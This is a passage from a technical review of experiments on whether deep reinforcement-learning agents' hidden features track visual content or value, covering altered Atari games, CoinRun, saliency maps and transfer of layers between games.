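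The hidden activity is more informative. The edits that made the agent play worst, such as filling in segments or changing the starting point, also produced the states furthest from the training states in the network's last layer. Filling in a segment changes few pixels and hardly affects what a good player could earn, so a layer organised by overall appearance or by optimal value should have kept the edited board close to familiar ones. The result fits better with a layer that responds to particular combinations of player position, enemy positions and filled segments. The agent had seen only some of these combinations, because the player always started in the same place and the enemies followed a fixed timetable.

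An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions, which gave it more varied experience, earned almost twice as much on the edited boards. Some of the brittleness therefore came from narrow training data, and this limits what such experiments can show about features. When an agent plays poorly on an unfamiliar screen, the network's outputs are wrong there, but its features may still group familiar screens by value.

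Atrey and colleagues also used Amidar, but changed only the displayed score, which has no effect on later rewards. Their agent was an actor-critic with DQN's convolutional design. They fixed the display at one number, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The edits reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because the agent died early.

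The agent's behaviour depended on a detail that should not have mattered. Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned which move to make at each score, because Amidar is deterministic and each score could mark a particular moment in the game during training. The experiment measured reward and not the critic's estimates, so we don't know whether the critic also depended on the score display.

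### Altered Breakout and other game modes

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, an actor-critic agent, on ordinary Breakout and tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own system, which learns rules about how objects affect one another and uses them to plan. Their system received a list of objects instead of an image, so to make the comparison fairer they also trained a version of A3C whose input labelled the objects. The table gives average scores per game.

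| Change to Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that keeps moving | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Raising the paddle by a few pixels should hardly affect the value of good play, and the Schema Network did about as well with the raised paddle as on the ordinary game, where it scored 36.33. A3C's low score suggests that its policy relied on the paddle's exact position. But Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score on the ordinary game, so the size of any drop is unknown. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames. Object labels made little difference in two of the four versions, so difficulty in finding the objects can't be the whole explanation.

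In another test, the bricks' value depended on their colour. The agents trained on a version in which bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one, with the losing bricks in random positions. At test time, all the losing bricks were on one side, so an agent that had learned what the colours meant should have aimed at the other. The Schema Network did so and scored 5.77, while A3C, using images alone, showed no preference and scored −3.80. However, A3C's critic could have learned the value of each colour without its actor learning to aim.

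Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested DQN itself, with 250 times as much training. Each agent trained for 50 million frames on the default mode of an Atari game and then, without further learning, played other modes that the game's makers had built in for variety. Some agents trained with regularisation, which combined a penalty on large weights with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

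| Game and change | DQN from default mode | Same, with regularisation | DQN trained on the changed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster vehicles, including buses | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: bunkers move sideways | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 |
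| Space Invaders: invaders invisible until hit | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 |

The moving bunkers are especially relevant because the best-known examples from the 2015 map were late-level screens with different bunkers but similar hidden-layer activity. The low score here suggests that the bunkers matter to the agent's performance at other times. It isn't clear whether the network handled the new positions badly or the old strategy left the cannon unprotected. Most of the other modes also change the rules or hide useful information, so they alter the true values as well as the image.

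In two of the three altered Freeway modes, scores first rose and then fell as the agent kept training on the default mode. Later training seems to have made the network more specific to that mode. Regularisation reduced this effect, which is consistent with the argument that weight decay removes parts of the features that the outputs don't need. But Farebrother and colleagues measured scores, not features, and regularisation lowered the score in Breakout.

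A 2025 survey by Echchahed and Castro suggests that the basic problem remains. They write that agents which learn directly from pixels generalise increasingly poorly as environments become more complex, even when the changes are minor. One family of remedies they describe, data augmentation, alters the training images in ways that should not affect the agent's decisions, which in effect trains the network to pass the first of the two tests.

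### Scenery that predicts reward

Sometimes an agent relies on irrelevant parts of the image because they predict reward during training. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in Sonic the Hedgehog, where their agents earned reward by moving right through 47 training levels. The timer and scoreboard in the corner changed as the agents progressed. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target reward on the training levels.

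The researchers then trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a network with DQN's convolutional design, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger network. The standard deviation between runs was about 40. Covering the scoreboard therefore helped, but it raised average reward by only about 10%.

Song and colleagues explain the problem by dividing the observation into two parts that both depend on the state. The first, f(s), shows the state the same way on every level, while the second, g(s), shows it differently on each level, as background scenery might. They show that when a linear policy is trained on a single level, many solutions perform equally well, each putting a share α of its weight on f and 1 − α on g.

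The same reasoning applies to value. Suppose f and g each indicate a value of 0.6 on a training level. A network that predicts αf + (1 − α)g is right for every α, so we can't tell from its training error which part it uses. If g indicates 0.2 on a new level where the true value is still 0.6, a network with α = 0.5 will predict 0.4. In a simplified version of their problem, the researchers prove that gradient descent can't remove the part of the solution that depends on g.

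They also tested whether networks could learn from g alone, which requires memorising each level. In one synthetic task, the network with DQN's convolutional design could memorise 30 levels but not 50, while a larger network could memorise two but not five. However, the agents in the image experiments learned policies directly, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their findings about network size extend to Q-learning.

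A similar effect appears in value estimates. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) describes PPO agents trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids hazards to reach a coin at the end of each level. For an agent trained on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, and the features behind the estimate focused on irrelevant background objects. The researchers suggest that the network had memorised how many steps remained. The agent completed over 99.9% of its training levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones.

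These background features are perceptual but help to predict value, like the information about levels that Garcin and colleagues found in critics. On the training levels, the network's layers might even place states with similar value close together. Swapping the backgrounds of these levels could test how much the value estimate and the features depend on them.

### Tracing value estimates to objects

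Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make them is to blur a small patch, measure the change in the action scores or value estimate, and repeat this across the image.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tested saliency maps on agents whose source of information was partly known. The researchers added a row of pixels to each game frame that encoded the action an expert would probably choose, then trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. The maps clearly distinguished the two groups in all three games, so saliency can detect reliance on a planted cue. The test did not involve value, because the agents learned from an expert's actions rather than from reward.

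It is harder to infer what a highlighted region means to the agent. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 11 papers and collected 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty were proposed explanations of what an agent had learned, but only three came with additional experimental evidence.

A single saliency map is not enough to show that a Breakout agent represents the value of a tunnel. The map may highlight the gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the gap wherever it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the screen, the highlight grew stronger or weaker depending on the gap's location. The agent's response therefore depended on screen position as well as on the tunnel.

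*Understanding RL Vision* traced the critic's value estimate to features in a hidden layer and then changed the network's weights. Its agent trained for about two billion steps on newly generated CoinRun levels. The researchers divided the activity of the third of the network's five convolutional layers into a small number of features, and calculated how much each one raised or lowered the value estimate. Several features responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and circular saws.

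Errors in the estimate show how directly it depended on these objects. It once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent activated the saw feature. In both cases, the true chance of success had not changed to match.

To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers edited the weights to make the agent blind to saws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a saw, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible in the game, the unedited agent hit them in 32.2% of levels. The edit therefore had about 39% of the effect of hiding the saws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

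This is good evidence that an intermediate layer represents objects and that the agent uses those representations, but it isn't evidence against later layers representing value. A network that estimates value from pixels needs intermediate steps, and detecting coins and saws is a sensible one. Grouping by value would be most likely in the later layers, which seemed to combine objects in ways the researchers found hard to interpret.

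A feature that seems to encode a valuable object may contribute less to the value estimate than whatever usually appears beside that object. In CoinRun's usual levels, the coin is always at the end, so the coin and the final wall predict reward equally well. Agents trained on these levels mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end when tested with the coin in random places. In one recorded run, the critic's value estimate also rose far more as the agent approached the wall than when the coin came into view.

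### Good scores with fixed visual features

Another argument for perceptual features is that an agent can play well with them alone. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced DQN's learned layers with hand-designed features, so the agent learned only the weights of a linear readout. These features were designed to copy some of the assumptions built into DQN's network. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that the 2015 paper concluded its features were as good as those DQN learns.

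The feature set, called Blob-PROST, is built from blobs, which are connected patches of a single colour. It records the relative positions of pairs of blobs, both within a frame and over time. One feature might be 1 when a white blob is a certain distance above and to the left of a red one, and 0 otherwise. The agent could use this to locate the ball relative to the paddle. There are 114,702,400 possible features, but most never occur in a given game.

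In this system, the predicted value of an action is the sum of the weights of the features present. The squared distance between two states is the number of features on which they differ. Learning can't change these distances, so the agent can learn accurate values without moving states of similar value closer together, as the theory of linear readouts allows.

A high score is therefore no evidence that an agent's features follow value. But the result doesn't show how DQN's features are organised, because two systems can reach similar scores in different ways. DQN's last hidden layer has only 512 units, so it can't keep a separate unit for every pair of coloured blobs. It has to combine or discard some of this information, and the training loss favours keeping what helps predict value.

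The fixed features also show why "value or perceptual features" can be a misleading choice. The features describe the screen, and the readout computes value from them. A DQN could make the same conversion gradually over several layers, with early layers mostly perceptual and later ones more closely related to value.

### Reusing layers in other games

If early layers describe the screen in general terms, they should be useful in other games. A later layer organised by the value of one game's states should be less useful in other games, though a new readout for the same game should still be able to use it. Tyo and Lipton (2020) tested this in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, using Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid.

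They trained a five-layer network on one game and copied its first two or four layers into a new network with random weights in the remaining layers. They then trained the new network on the same game or a different one, with the copied layers either frozen or still learning. With four layers frozen, the agent could learn only a new linear readout.

The results depended heavily on the game. On Krull, an agent with four frozen layers from another Krull agent learned faster and reached a higher final score than one trained from scratch. Two frozen layers from either Krull or Berzerk also helped, which fits the idea that early layers are more general. On Berzerk, even layers from another Berzerk agent didn't help. On River Raid, no agent with four frozen layers learned to play well, even when the layers came from a successful River Raid agent.

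In River Raid, those four layers had already supported good play through a linear readout, so they contained the necessary information, but a new agent could not learn to use it. One possible reason is that the original agent's features suited the states that a skilled player reaches, whereas a new agent starts by playing badly and sees other states. A failure to transfer to a different game therefore doesn't prove that the features were specific to the first game's values. The experiment also covered only three games, with three runs per condition. Halvagal and colleagues' comparison of DQN and PPO across Atari games has similar limits.

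Transfer generally worked better when the copied layers could keep learning. Farebrother and colleagues moved regularised DQNs between modes of the same game, varying how many layers they copied but always letting those layers keep learning. In Space Invaders with moving bunkers, a network that started with only the old convolutional layers scored 998.1 after 50 million frames, compared with 1,033.5 for one that started with all the old weights and 753.6 for one trained from scratch. Most of the reusable learning was evidently in the convolutional layers.

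In the Freeway mode with more and faster vehicles, reusing only the convolutional layers gave a score of 0.7, compared with 25.4 for reusing the whole network. Rewards are rare in this mode, and Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the old weights help mainly by making the agent move up the screen from the start. If so, the benefit came largely from the final layers and had little to do with general visual features.

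*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a much larger study, used a maze in which only the goal changed. It trained DQNs to reach one goal on a 15-by-15 grid, using images that showed the agent's position but not the goal. It then froze the features and trained a new value network on them for each of 173 possible goals. It did this for 150 sets of features, from networks with different hidden units, extra training losses and random seeds, giving 25,950 combinations.

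With the kind of hidden unit used in DQN, features trained on value alone made learning slower than starting from scratch. Many of the feature sets with these units worked well for goals close to the original, but much worse than starting from scratch for goals that were hard to reach from it. Features that recorded only the agent's position should have worked about equally well for every goal, so training for one goal had affected what these features represented.

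Grouping by value could explain this pattern. Two squares at equal distances on opposite sides of the old goal have the same value. If the features barely distinguish them, a new network will struggle when the goal moves next to one of them. But grouping by best action would cause similar trouble, because squares that shared a best move for the old goal may need different moves for the new one. The experiment is therefore evidence against purely positional features, but it doesn't show that value replaced position.

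The type of hidden unit mattered more than any of the extra losses. With units that turn each number into 20 outputs, one for each range of values, only a few outputs are active at once. The features then transferred well to near and distant goals, even without an extra loss. A standard layer of the same width did not have this effect. Two networks that learn the same values from the same images can therefore differ greatly in how well their features transfer.

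None of the frozen features beat training from scratch when the new value function was linear. The successful transfers all used a new network with two hidden layers. The researchers suggest that reusable features may emerge in earlier layers, with later layers combining them for a particular task. If so, an agent's early features could be perceptual while its last hidden layer depends heavily on value.

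They also found that, in three Atari games, features from a Rainbow agent trained on the default mode helped new agents learn other modes. The DQNs that Farebrother and colleagues tested in such modes without further training had done badly. The comparison is loose because the agents differed. But both results make sense if the features retain useful information about the new screens and the old mapping from features to values no longer fits.
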